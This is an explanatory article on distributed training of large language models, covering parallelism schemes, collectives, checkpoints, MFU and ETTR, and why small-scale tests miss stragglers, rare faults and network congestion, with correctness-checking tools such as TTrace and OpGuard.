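# Why changes to distributed training infrastructure are expensive to test

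## The parts of a training cluster and the changes engineers make to them

Distributed training means training one AI model on many chips at once. A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeats a calculation, called the training step, on new text to adjust the parameters until the model predicts text well. The chips that do the arithmetic are called accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A node is one machine, commonly with eight accelerators, and a fast network joins the nodes into a cluster. A layer of software between the model and the hardware splits the work across the accelerators, moves data between them, saves progress and restarts the job when something breaks.

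Engineers keep changing that software to make training faster or to lose less time to failures. These changes should not alter the mathematics of training. To test a change, engineers check whether the results are still correct and whether the job runs faster or more reliably. The answers can depend on how many accelerators are used. While accelerators run a test, they are not training the model.

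Training takes many chips because a large model does not fit on one. NVIDIA's technical report *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists what training keeps in memory for Meta's Llama 405B: about 810 gigabytes of parameters, 1,620 of gradients (the corrections a step computes for the parameters), 4,860 of optimiser state (the extra numbers used to turn gradients into updates) and 5,575 of activations (intermediate results). Meta trained the model on GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, so it takes at least 161 of them just to hold this data, without considering speed.

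### One step on 16 accelerators

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, illustrates the splitting with 16 GPUs, numbered 0 to 15. The same layout is useful for following one step, assuming the GPUs sit in two nodes of eight. GPUs 0 to 7 together hold one full copy of the model, and GPUs 8 to 15 hold another. Within each copy, four GPUs hold the first half of the layers and four hold the second half. Each GPU runs one process of the job, called a rank.

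1. Forward pass. Each copy takes its own share of the text. GPUs 0 to 3 run it through the first half of the layers and send the activations to GPUs 4 to 7, which run the second half and compute the loss, a number for how badly the model predicted the text. GPUs 8 to 15 do the same with different text.
2. Backward pass. The calculation runs through the layers in reverse, from GPUs 4 to 7 back to GPUs 0 to 3, and yields a gradient for every parameter.
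3. Gradient exchange. GPU 0 and GPU 8 hold the same slice of the model but have processed different text, so their gradients differ. They add them together. GPUs 1 and 9 do likewise, and so on up to 7 and 15.
4. Update. The optimiser on each rank applies the summed gradients to its slice. The two copies are identical again, and the next step begins.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence on a 100,000-GPU Meta cluster, where a normal training step takes about 20 seconds.

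This kind of training is synchronous, so no rank can run ahead. Suppose GPU 13 takes 11 seconds to do work that the others finish in 10. GPU 12, which shares its layers, waits for it at every layer. GPU 9, which holds the earlier layers, waits for gradients to come back. GPU 5, its counterpart in the other copy of the model, waits at the gradient exchange and then delays its own neighbours in the next step. As a result, all 16 ranks take about 11 seconds. Engineers call the slow rank a straggler. If a rank fails completely, the whole job normally stops, because the exchange cannot finish without it.

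### What the ranks send one another

The gradient exchange is a collective, a communication step that involves a whole group of ranks. *Collective Communication for Distributed LLM Systems* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) singles out four collectives as the most important. If GPU 0 has the gradients (1, 2) for two parameters and GPU 8 has (3, 4), an all-reduce adds them and leaves (4, 6) on both. A reduce-scatter also adds them but leaves only a share on each GPU, 4 on GPU 0 and 6 on GPU 8. An all-gather collects the shares so that both GPUs hold (4, 6). In an all-to-all, every rank sends a different piece of data to every other rank. These names specify only the result. The communication library, such as NVIDIA's widely used NCCL, determines whether the data travel round a ring or along a tree, and engineers can change that route without changing the model.

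The collectives a job needs depend on its parallelism scheme, which is how it divides the work. There are five basic schemes, and large jobs combine them.

**Data parallelism** gives each copy of the model different text. The copies exchange gradients once per step, and the amount of data they exchange grows with the size of the model. Many jobs also divide the optimiser state among the copies to save memory. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that these jobs replace the all-reduce with a reduce-scatter of gradients and an all-gather of parameters.

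**Tensor parallelism** splits the weight matrices inside a layer across several accelerators, so that each computes part of the layer's output. The accelerators must combine their partial results in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Engineers therefore prefer to keep this traffic inside one node, where the links are fastest.

**Pipeline parallelism** splits a model's layers into stages on different accelerators and cuts the batch of text into micro-batches, so that later stages can start before earlier ones have processed the whole batch. For each micro-batch, a stage sends activations to the next stage and gradients to the previous one. These are transfers between two ranks, not collectives. Stages idle while the pipeline fills and drains. With two stages and eight micro-batches, idle time is one eighth of working time, according to the simplest case of the formula in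 the Llama 3 paper.

**Context parallelism** cuts a long text into segments and divides them among ranks. The ranks need each other's segments only in the attention layers, where each token (a word or piece of one) draws on other tokens, so they exchange data once per attention layer in each pass. Meta uses an all-gather to exchange the keys and values, the parts of the attention calculation that other segments need.

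**Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router picks a few sub-networks, called experts, for each token. The experts sit on different accelerators, so each mixture-of-experts layer needs one all-to-all to send tokens out and another to bring the results back, in both the forward and backward passes. The amounts of data sent vary with the router's choices. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, this traffic can take up to 60% of training time without optimisation, according to NVIDIA's report.

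The number of GPUs in a job is the product of its group sizes. The 16-GPU example has two-way tensor, context, pipeline and data parallelism, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Meta trained Llama 405B on most of its text with 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. A job's training recipe consists of its parallelism scheme, memory options, kernels (the small programs that run on the accelerator) and communication options.

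Not all of this traffic lengthens the training step, since an accelerator can often compute while data move. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that tensor-parallel traffic often has no computation to overlap with, that pipeline and expert traffic overlaps partly, and that data-parallel traffic, though large in volume, often overlaps well. An engineer could therefore double the speed of a gradient exchange without shortening the step.

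### Checkpoints and two measures of efficiency

Accelerators lose their memory when a job stops, so the job regularly writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything it needs to continue. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the contents. The job saves the parameters and the optimiser state from the accelerators. With the common Adam optimiser, that state consists of a high-precision copy of the model and two running statistics per parameter. The job also saves the position in the training data, the random-number generator's state, the step number and the learning-rate schedule from the ordinary processors. This second group is tiny compared with the first, but a job that restores it wrongly will repeat or skip text.

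At ByteDance, a checkpoint of a 175-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs took an average of 200 seconds to reach storage, far longer than a training step. Each rank saves its own slice, so a job that restarts with a different parallelism scheme has to divide the checkpoint again.

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is one measure of how well a job uses its hardware. It is the share of the accelerators' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's own computation (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). An ordinary model with N parameters needs about 6N operations per token for the forward and backward passes together. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters used for each token. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations for a step of one million tokens. Sixteen accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second each could do 1.6 ×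 10¹⁷ operations in ten seconds, so if the step takes ten seconds, MFU is 37.5%.

That is a realistic value. Meta reached 38 to 43% with Llama 405B, and Jiang and colleagues reached 55.2% with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. The models and clusters differ, so the gap can't be used to rank the two companies' software.

Effective training time ratio (ETTR) is productive training time divided by wall-clock time. Productive time is awkward to measure directly, and *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) counts the losses instead:

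ETTR = 1 − (start-up time + number of failures × recovery time) / wall-clock time

Recovery time here includes shutting down, loading the checkpoint and repeating the steps done since it was saved. If a 24-hour job takes 20 minutes to start and fails four times, taking 13 minutes to recover each time, it loses 72 of its 1,440 minutes and its ETTR is 95%.

Definitions vary, which matters when someone quotes a high figure. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) also treat the time a job waits in the queue for machines as lost, along with the time checkpointing adds to a run. Two hours of queueing would bring the same job down to 88%.

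An engineer needs both ratios because a change can improve one while worsening the other. Saving checkpoints more often raises ETTR because there is less work to repeat after a failure, but it lowers MFU if each save slows the steps around it.

### Four kinds of change

Changes to the *parallelism scheme* alter how the job divides the model and the data. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* describes one such change, called Parallel Folding. Earlier frameworks required expert parallelism to fit inside the data-parallel group, so a job on 256 GPUs with eight-way data parallelism could spread a layer's experts over at most eight GPUs. Parallel Folding lets the attention layers and the experts use separate layouts, so a job on the same 256 GPUs can spread the experts over 64. Engineers judge these changes by throughput per accelerator, or MFU, provided the job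 still fits in memory.

Changes to *collective communication* alter how the data travel. Meta replaced parts of NCCL with its own library, NCCLX, which among other things avoids copying data into intermediate buffers and keeps the accelerator's computing units free during transfers. Si and colleagues measured step time, which fell by up to 12% for Llama 4 models, and start-up, which was up to 11 times faster at 96,000 GPUs. Step time is the right test because, as Song and colleagues point out, a faster collective helps only if it shortens the critical path, the chain of operations that determines how long the step takes.

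Engineers usually measure *checkpointing* by the stall, the time training stops during a save. ByteCheckpoint, built by Wan and colleagues, writes to storage in the background and uses a format that does not depend on the parallelism scheme. Its stalls were on average 54 times shorter than those of existing open-source systems. A test also has to load the checkpoint and continue training from it, because a job can have short stalls and still resume from the wrong state.

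*Failure detection and recovery* covers everything between a fault and the next productive step. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps spare machines running, already self-checked, so that a failure does not send the whole job back to the scheduler. In a benchmark on 16,384 GPUs, this made recovery up to 10.87 times faster. Engineers can measure the effect of such a change directly by recovery time and ultimately by ETTR. The complete system reached an ETTR of up to 97% in a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, though the spare machines account for only part of that.

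Some recovery changes do alter the mathematics of training. Salpekar and colleagues designed a system in which only the copy of the model with the fault restarts, while the others keep training. Stalls at about 100,000 GPUs fell from 10 minutes to 3, and effective training time rose from 44% to 80%. But the steps taken during a restart use less data than they should, so the team also had to check whether this harms the finished model. They extrapolated from tests on 256 GPUs and found no significant effect on final quality.

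### How a change reaches the production job

*A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Xi, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes the four-stage loop that such changes go through. The paper, written mostly by people who work at Alibaba, introduces PrismLLM, an emulator that runs a few ranks for real and imitates the rest.

Engineers begin with the telemetry, the measurements and error records from current and earlier runs, and set a target such as a shorter training step or lower memory use. They then implement the change, which can involve everything from the Python code that organises the job to the communication library and the kernels. They test it at small scale to check correctness, rule out obvious slowdowns and get a preliminary idea of the speed. Production jobs occupy most of the GPUs, so an engineer may have a few hundred, or a few tens, for development and testing.

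The last stage is the rollout into the production job. Engineers can apply the change only when the job is at a checkpoint or already restarting after a failure. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes in three months, 17.3% of all recorded incidents. After the rollout, the Alibaba engineers watch throughput and stability on the live system. If either gets worse, they return to a stable checkpoint and debug on the small set of machines. If they can't reproduce the fault there, they sometimes have to take over the entire production cluster to do so.

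## Why a small test misses what happens at full scale

A fault or slowdown in the production job may never appear on the small set of machines that engineers use for testing, for four reasons. A larger job has more ranks and must wait for the slowest one. It also has more parts that can fail. Engineers have to change a job to fit it on fewer machines. And a large job sends traffic through layers of switches that a small job never uses.

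### Waiting for the slowest rank

A synchronous step ends when the slowest rank finishes. Suppose each rank needs 10 seconds on average for its own work, with normally distributed random variation of 1%, or 0.1 seconds. Suppose also that the ranks vary independently and wait for one another once, at the end of the step. The average step time is then

step time = 10 s + 0.1 s × m(n)

where m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.42 for 8 ranks, 2.34 for 64, 3.25 for 1,024 and 3.97 for 16,384. The expected delay is therefore about 1.4% on 8 ranks and about 4% on 16,384.

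That gap does little harm if it applies equally to the old and new versions of the software, but it matters when the change itself affects the waiting. For example, a change that halves the random variation saves 0.7% on 8 ranks and 2% on 16,384. Another change might add a second point, halfway through the step, where all ranks wait. Each half then has a variation of about 0.07 seconds (0.1 divided by √2), and the job waits for the slowest rank twice. The delay rises from 1.4% to 2.0% on 8 ranks and from 4.0% to 5.6% on 16,384, so a slowdown of 0.6% in the small test becomes 1.6% in production.

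Persistently slow machines affect large jobs more than small ones. If one node in 1,000 is slow, the chance that a job on n nodes contains at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 0.8% for 8 nodes and 87% for 2,048 nodes (16,384 GPUs). If a slow node takes 10% longer than the rest and the other nodes wait for it, the small job takes 0.08% longer on average and the large one 8.7% longer.

Both calculations assume independence, which often fails in practice, partly because slowdowns persist. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a communication library that adapts to degraded links, cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns due to network congestion. With steps of 20 seconds, as in Meta's 100,000-GPU job, that is 216 steps in a row. A ten-minute test can easily fall entirely inside or outside such a period, so repeating steps within the test doesn't average out the effect.

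Slowness also concentrates in a few machines. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 63 nodes, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, on which several Korean companies trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. Operators sometimes excluded a node from a job because it had failed, slowed down or looked suspicious. Over 73 days, three nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions, and operators repeatedly excluded two of those three because training on them had slowed down.

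If an engineer picked 8 of those 63 nodes at random, the chance of getting at least one of the three would be 34%. The production job used 60 nodes and kept 3 spare, so it could avoid all three only if they were the spares. The result of a small test on such a cluster therefore depends heavily on which nodes the scheduler assigns.

Finally, some variation affects all ranks together. Meta noticed that throughput in the Llama 3 405B run varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, because midday heat changed the GPUs' clock speeds. This kind of variation does not grow with the number of ranks, but it is as large as many of the gains engineers hope to find, so comparing a morning run with an afternoon run can mislead at any scale.

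### Faults too rare for a small cluster

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of the Llama 3 405B training run. If the job used all 16,384 GPUs throughout, it used about 21.2 million GPU-hours and was interrupted on average once every 50,700 GPU-hours.

A week-long test on 64 GPUs uses 10,752 GPU-hours, so the expected number of interruptions is 0.21. If interruptions arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of having none is e^(−0.21), or about 81%. For a 95% chance of at least one, an engineer needs to run the test for about three times the average interval between interruptions, or 152,000 GPU-hours. The same 152,000 GPU-hours take a little over nine hours on 16,384 GPUs but 99 days on 64, and few teams can wait that long to find out whether a change works.

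Any particular type of fault is rarer still. Meta attributed 35 of the 419 interruptions to network switches and cables. At the same rate per GPU, a 64-GPU cluster would go 13 months on average between faults of this type.

People often quote a different figure for this run, 2.78 hours between interruptions. It comes from dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones for things like firmware upgrades and changes to the configuration or dataset. Unexpected interruptions came every 3.09 hours on average, and that is the relevant figure for testing fault handling.

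Meta also has a model of time to failure by job size. Kokolis and colleagues analysed 11 months of data from two research clusters and fitted a simple formula:

mean time to failure = 1 / (number of nodes × failures per node per day)

The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days. At that rate, a job on 64 GPUs (8 nodes) should fail about once every 19 days, a job on 16,384 GPUs every 1.8 hours, and a job on 131,072 GPUs about every 14 minutes. The last two figures are extrapolations, because the data only go up to about 4,000 GPUs.

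The formula is less reliable for small jobs. It predicts a failure every 154 days for jobs on 8 GPUs, but Kokolis and colleagues observed one every 47.7 days. They attribute the irregular results for small jobs mostly to experimental use that makes several nodes fail together. They also report a failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, while the formula predicts one every 29 hours. The 7.9 hours looks like a mistake or a figure for a larger job, because elsewhere they report a failure around every 10 hours for jobs on about 4,000 GPUs.

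Newer reports give rates in the same range. The table converts them to common units, assuming eight GPUs per node, and shows the chance that 64 GPUs run for a week without a failure.

| Cluster or job | GPUs | Failures per 1,000 node-days | GPU-hours per failure | Chance of none in a week on 64 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta research cluster 1 (Kokolis and colleagues) | 16,000 | 6.5 | 29,500 | 69% |
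| Meta research cluster 2 (Kokolis and colleagues) | 8,000 | 2.3 | 82,100 | 88% |
| Llama 3 405B run | 16,384 | 3.8 | 50,700 | 81% |
| Solar Open cluster, 2025 (Lablup) | 504 | 4.9 | 39,100 | 76% |
| Meta recurring job, 2026 paper (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | 2.3 | 83,500 | 88% |
| Meta at larger scale, 2026 paper (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 100,000 | 6.4 | 30,000 | 70% |

The definitions of failure differ, so small differences between the rows mean little. The figures for the research clusters cover failures of nodes and other hardware, the Llama 3 figure includes software bugs, and the 17 failures on the Solar Open cluster include some cases of degraded performance. With only 17 failures, chance alone also leaves the true rate on that cluster uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 3 to 8 per 1,000 node-days.

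*FFTrainer* (2025), which proposes a faster way to recover from failures, gives 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures for most commodity GPUs. This is longer than several intervals in the table because it excludes network, storage and software failures. The GPU-related categories in Meta's list for Llama 3 add up to 268 interruptions, or one per 79,000 GPU-hours, which is close to *FFTrainer*'s range.

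The two rows from Salpekar and colleagues are harder to reconcile. At the failure rate they measured on 32,000 GPUs, a job on 100,000 should fail about every 50 minutes, but they report a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often. Something besides the number of GPUs must have changed, so a failure rate measured at one size is a rough guide to the rate at another, even within one company.

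The failure rate also changes over time. On Meta's larger research cluster, it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days within a year. A driver bug was the main cause in late 2023, and a handful of nodes with bad network links caused a spike in the summer of 2024. New health checks also raised the apparent rate by catching faults that had gone unnoticed. The number of failures an engineer sees in a week therefore depends on that week's faults as well as on the software being tested.

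Even if a fault occurs during a small test, recovery may be faster than it would be at full scale. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up all the connections in their version of NCCL took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, an almost twelvefold increase in time for about six times as many GPUs. Set-up time also depends on the software. *FFTrainer* cites a case where it took 1,000 seconds on only 2,048 GPUs.

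### Shrinking a job changes it

A small job often can't be a scaled-down version of the large one, though the calculations so far treat it as one. Meta's layout for Llama 405B split each copy of the model over 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, so a team with 64 GPUs can't run even one copy in that layout.

With 128 GPUs, a team could run one copy of the model instead of 128 and give it the same share of the text. Each GPU would do much the same computation as in production but would need far more memory. By NVIDIA's figures for this model, the gradients and optimiser state take 6,480 gigabytes. Meta divides them among the copies, so in production each of the 16,384 GPUs holds about 0.4 gigabytes. With one copy, each of the 128 GPUs would have to hold about 51 gigabytes of its 80. The team may have to reduce the amount of text or turn on memory-saving options that production doesn't need.

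Engineers normally fix the number of tokens per step, because changing it alters the mathematics of training. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy of the model got half as many sequences. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) fell from 43% to 41%, which Meta attributes to the smaller share per copy. If a test ran the full batch on one copy, each step would take about 128 times as long as in the 16,384-GPU run.

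Xi and colleagues, the PrismLLM team, give two examples from their own work of how such adjustments spoil a test. One concerns pipeline scheduling. To reduce idle time, engineers often give each accelerator several separate chunks of layers instead of one continuous block. This is called virtual pipeline parallelism. With p stages, v chunks per stage and b micro-batches, the idle time as a share of working time is

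(p − 1) / (v × b)

Suppose production uses 16 stages, 4 chunks per stage and 64 micro-batches. Idle time is then 15/256, or 5.9%. If a test uses 4 stages, 4 chunks per stage and 4 micro-batches, idle time is 3/16, or 18.8%. A change that halves idle time would look about three times as valuable in the test as in production.

The problem gets worse if memory is so tight that the engineer has to go down to two micro-batches. That is fewer than the number of chunks, which leaves too little data to run the pipeline. The engineer then has to write special handling for a case that can never occur in production, so the team ends up testing code that it will not deploy.

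The other example is activation offloading, which moves some activations from the accelerator to the machine's ordinary memory after the forward pass and brings them back for the backward pass. Engineers have to choose which activations to move and when to move them in each direction. The accelerator runs out of memory if the activations come back too early, and the computation stalls if they come back too late. The transfers can also interfere with other communication.

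These choices depend on how much memory is free, how long each piece of computation takes and when the pipeline needs the data. A smaller job changes all three. It may even have a different bottleneck, with arithmetic limiting the speed of the small job and memory limiting the large one. Offloading could then seem to add only overhead in the test but be essential in production, or the other way round.

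Xi and colleagues also point out how many settings an engineer has to change to study one part of the system. Suppose someone wants to improve the overlap of communication and computation between two middle stages of a pipeline. The pipeline needs at least four stages to have two middle ones. To keep four stages on a small cluster, the engineer must cut data, tensor or expert parallelism, and then adjust the batch size and the number of chunks to match. The settings that work best in the test may then be useless for the real job.

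These arguments draw on the experience of people who built an emulator as an alternative to small tests, and they don't show how often a small test gives the wrong answer. Still, the memory and pipeline arithmetic above holds regardless of who makes the argument, and the Solar Open project had a similar problem in practice. When its engineers went from 16 to 60 nodes, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second (presumably per GPU), a loss of 22%. They had divided the model's parameters over all the nodes. To recover the speed, they switched to dividing them within groups of ten nodes. They had much less reason to prefer this layout at 16 nodes.

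### Traffic that crosses many switches

A small job can also leave part of the network unused. In the cluster that Meta used for Llama 3, each rack holds 16 GPUs connected by a switch. A second layer of switches joins 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs, with enough capacity for all of them to communicate at full speed. A third layer joins eight pods, but has only a seventh of the capacity needed for full-speed traffic between them. A test on up to 3,072 GPUs can run inside one pod without sending any traffic through the third layer.

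Distance also adds delay. Salpekar and colleagues report that on Meta's 100,000-GPU network, a message between racks in the same zone takes 7 times as long to arrive as one within a rack. A message between zones takes 15 times as long, and one between buildings takes 30 times as long.

These delays add up in a collective. A ring all-reduce among n ranks needs 2(n − 1) successive transfers, which is 14 for 8 ranks and 254 for 128. If each has a delay of 20 microseconds, the total is 0.3 milliseconds for 8 ranks and 5 milliseconds for 128, before counting the time to move the data. A change that reduces the number of successive transfers may therefore look worthless on 8 ranks.

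Large networks also offer several paths between the same two machines, which can cause a kind of congestion that doesn't occur between two nodes on the same switch. Switches commonly choose a path by hashing a flow's addresses, which in effect picks a random path and keeps it for the whole flow. *Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (2026) explains that this method relies on having many flows to even out the load. Training produces a few very large flows, all at the same moment. If eight equal flows choose at random among eight paths, the chance that each gets its own path is only 0.24%. Otherwise at least two share a path and run at half speed, and in a synchronous job the other machines wait for them.

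Good engineering can reduce network contention. Meta split the traffic between each pair of GPUs into 16 flows and improved the hashing, and it ran the cluster without the usual congestion control. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports no congestion in the core of the network when a single job trained GPT models, and all-reduce between machines reached similar bandwidth regardless of the number of participants. Congestion did occur on machines where all GPUs shared one network card, but a test on two such machines would have revealed it. Whether contention appears as a job grows therefore depends on the network and on what else is running.

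In *When Scaling Fails*, Gopalan and Ali (2026) measured how much performance a job can lose. They ran synchronous data-parallel training on 4 to 64 nodes and recorded throughput and the variation in step time (standard deviation divided by mean). They then repeated the runs with a software layer that briefly delays ranks that reach a collective too early, so that the ranks arrive closer together.

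| Nodes | Samples per second | Share of linear scaling from 4 nodes | Variation in step time | Effect of pacing on throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 100% | 2% | −0.6% |
| 8 | 1,980 | 97% | 4% | +0.8% |
| 16 | 3,600 | 88% | 9% | +3.3% |
| 32 | 5,800 | 71% | 15% | +7.8% |
| 64 | 8,200 | 50% | 22% | +11.0% |

The last column shows how a test on a few machines can mislead. An engineer who tried the pacing layer on four nodes would have found a slight loss and probably dropped it. On 64 nodes, the layer raised throughput by 11% and reduced the variation in step time from 22% to 9%.

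The simple model of random noise can't explain these results. With independent noise, the slowest rank's time should become steadier as ranks are added, because the largest of many draws varies less than the largest of a few. But Gopalan and Ali found eleven times as much variation on 64 nodes as on 4. Noise of the size they saw on 4 nodes would also reduce throughput by only a few percent on 64, far less than half. They attribute the results to a mix of congestion, waiting and uneven paths between GPUs and network cards.

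However, their experiment doesn't separate these causes. Gopalan and Ali also don't name the clusters, GPU models or networks, so other engineers can't easily tell whether their own cluster would behave the same way. The results show that problems can start at small scale, but 64 nodes is few compared with the thousands in a production job, and the results don't show how bad the problems get at 2,048 nodes.

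Traffic from other jobs also causes congestion. According to *MonkeyTree* (2026), a paper on moving jobs around a shared cluster, the worst congestion occurs when the data-parallel collectives of different jobs collide. In *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy*, Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) ran jobs alone and side by side on several supercomputers, including Alps, Leonardo, LUMI and JUPITER, using up to 2,400 GPUs. They ran them both on reserved parts of the machines and through the normal queue. They conclude that scaling results from a job running alone can be misleading, since its placement and its neighbours can change its performance considerably.

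The benchmark runs real collective communication but replaces the computation with timed pauses. On one LUMI node, real data-parallel training took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark. Communication therefore takes up too large a share of the benchmark's time, and slowdowns in real jobs are probably smaller than those it measures.

The largest jobs span several data centres, which creates conditions that a test in one building can't reproduce. In *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026) studied the congestion that occurs when traffic from a distant site meets local traffic at its destination. Congestion control takes several milliseconds to react over such distances, and by then the switches have dropped many packets. The researchers proposed storing the dropped packets near the destination and delivering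 them later, which shortened the training step by up to 14%. They had to rely on large simulations and a hardware prototype, so their own change is also hard to test at full scale.

Storage can become congested in the same way. Initial tests of the Solar Open set-up on 2 to 4 nodes showed no major problem. On 60 nodes, starting the job took more than 8 hours instead of a few minutes. The training program was meant to read large files in sequence, but the storage system received so many small, scattered requests that they overwhelmed the service that tracks file locations. Each node's traffic looked normal on its own, and the teams found the cause only by correlating measurements from the application, the scheduler, the network and the storage. After they split the files by rank and changed some storage settings, start-up took less than 8 minutes.

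### Which changes a small test misjudges

Small tests are least reliable for changes to the *parallelism scheme*, because an engineer has to alter the scheme itself to fit the job on fewer machines. The network also affects the result, since a new scheme sends different traffic over different distances. Reducing only the number of copies of the model distorts the test less, provided each copy still fits in memory with its share of the optimiser state.

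Collective communication slows down at full scale mainly because of the network and because ranks wait for each other. A test with a few ranks can check that an all-reduce returns the right sum, but it can't show how the all-reduce behaves with hundreds of successive transfers, colliding flows or a slow rank in the group. Tensor-parallel collectives are an exception when they stay inside one node, because a group of eight GPUs is the same in a test as in production. Production still has many more groups that could contain a slow member.

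An engineer can test on a few nodes whether a checkpoint contains everything it should, but thousands of ranks writing at once may overload shared storage that handles eight nodes easily. The save also has to wait for the slowest rank to finish writing.

*Failure detection and recovery* is hard to check in a small test because faults are rare. Engineers can cause faults on purpose, but only the kinds they have thought of. Even then, the time needed to reconnect all the ranks depends on the size of the job.

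Small tests miss little about changes that affect only the work inside one accelerator. The Solar Open engineers gained 13.7% in speed by fixing mismatched number formats in the part of the model that routes tokens to experts, and 14.5% by avoiding unnecessary padding in matrix multiplications. Engineers can look for such waste on a single node, as long as the matrices have the same shapes as in production. The kernel should then run about as fast in the large job if the hardware is healthy and there is no competing traffic. How much it shortens the full training step is less certain, because a rank that finishes early may just wait longer for the others.

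## Checking the results and telling software bugs from faulty chips

Before engineers measure whether a change makes training faster, they check that the changed program still computes what the old one did. This is the cheapest test because it needs few steps and few machines, often just one node. Training a small model with two-way tensor, pipeline and data parallelism fills eight accelerators and uses three of the five parallelism schemes at once. Wan and colleagues describe a standard check of this size in ByteRobust, ByteDance's recovery system. Each machine loads fixed weights and runs one training step on fixed input, and the system compares the machines' outputs bit by bit.

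### What counts as the same result

Two correct programs can produce slightly different numbers, because computers round after every addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. A program that adds 100,000,000, then 1, then −100,000,000 gets 0, but one that adds the two large numbers first gets 1. A new parallelism scheme or a new route for an all-reduce changes the order in which the ranks' numbers are added, so it usually changes the last digits of the gradients even if nothing is wrong.

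Engineers have to decide how closely the results of the old and new versions must match. The loosest test compares their loss curves, and *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that this test could easily miss. ByteDance was training a vision-language model on about 1,000 GPUs. A kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table (the table that turns tokens into numbers) had a race condition, meaning that its result depended on the timing of parallel threads. It corrupted a few numbers on one GPU. The loss first differed from that of a correct run at step 3,081, by 0.00001 on a loss of more than 4. An alert on gradient size eventually went off, and experts then spent five days on repeated experiments without finding the cause.

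A stricter test compares the tensors (arrays of numbers) inside the model and accepts differences below some tolerance. No single tolerance works everywhere, because a difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the model's raw output scores but indicate a serious bug in a normalisation constant.

The strictest test requires the two programs' outputs to match bit for bit. The result is unambiguous, but the test works only if both programs do their arithmetic in the same order.

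### Comparing a change with a reference

TTrace, a tool for checking distributed training, compares a distributed run with a run of the same model on a single accelerator. It records the intermediate tensors in both and flags those that differ by more than rounding should cause. It estimates that limit by perturbing the numbers slightly and measuring the effect. This approach suits changes to the parallelism scheme, because the single-accelerator run doesn't use one. But it needs a trusted single-accelerator version, and a large model doesn't fit on one accelerator.

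Zhou and colleagues tested TTrace on 20 bugs from ByteDance's production jobs. Only four had a single-GPU version, so the researchers supplied a multi-GPU reference for the other 16. TTrace flagged 11 of the 20 and on average narrowed the cause to about 7 modules, or 46 kernels. It missed bugs that changed only a few numbers by tiny amounts, because those changes fell within its tolerance. TTrace may do better on ordinary mistakes, since a competitor ran this test and used bugs that engineers had sent to its own system after simpler methods failed.

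TrainVerify uses symbolic reasoning, without a training run, to check that a parallel plan is mathematically equivalent to the model on one device. Suppose one device would compute y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a tensor-parallel plan gives the first product to rank 0 and the second to rank 1. An all-reduce then gives both ranks w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whatever the values are. Without the all-reduce, rank 0 continues with w₁x₁ alone and the proof fails. Engineers don't have to find an input that exposes the mistake, and rounding doesn't affect the proof. However, the proof covers only the plan, so TrainVerify would not catch a race condition in a kernel the plan uses.

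OpGuard, which Zhou and colleagues built at the University of Michigan and ByteDance, compares two real runs bit by bit. It works as follows:

1. Engineers choose a reference run, such as an older version of the software or the same version with the new feature turned off. Both runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same data and random numbers.
2. OpGuard runs each program for a few steps to find operations that occur in both, such as an attention block or a layer normalisation.
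3. It runs both programs again with a small extra kernel before and after each of these operations. The kernel reduces the whole tensor to a short fingerprint, so OpGuard doesn't have to store the tensor.
4. It matches up the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for small differences in order, and shows the first operation where they differ.

The fingerprint uses XOR, an operation on two bits that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The order in which the numbers are combined doesn't matter, so the fingerprint doesn't depend on how the job splits the tensor. With a plain XOR, a single flipped bit always changes the fingerprint, but two flips at the same bit position in different numbers cancel out.

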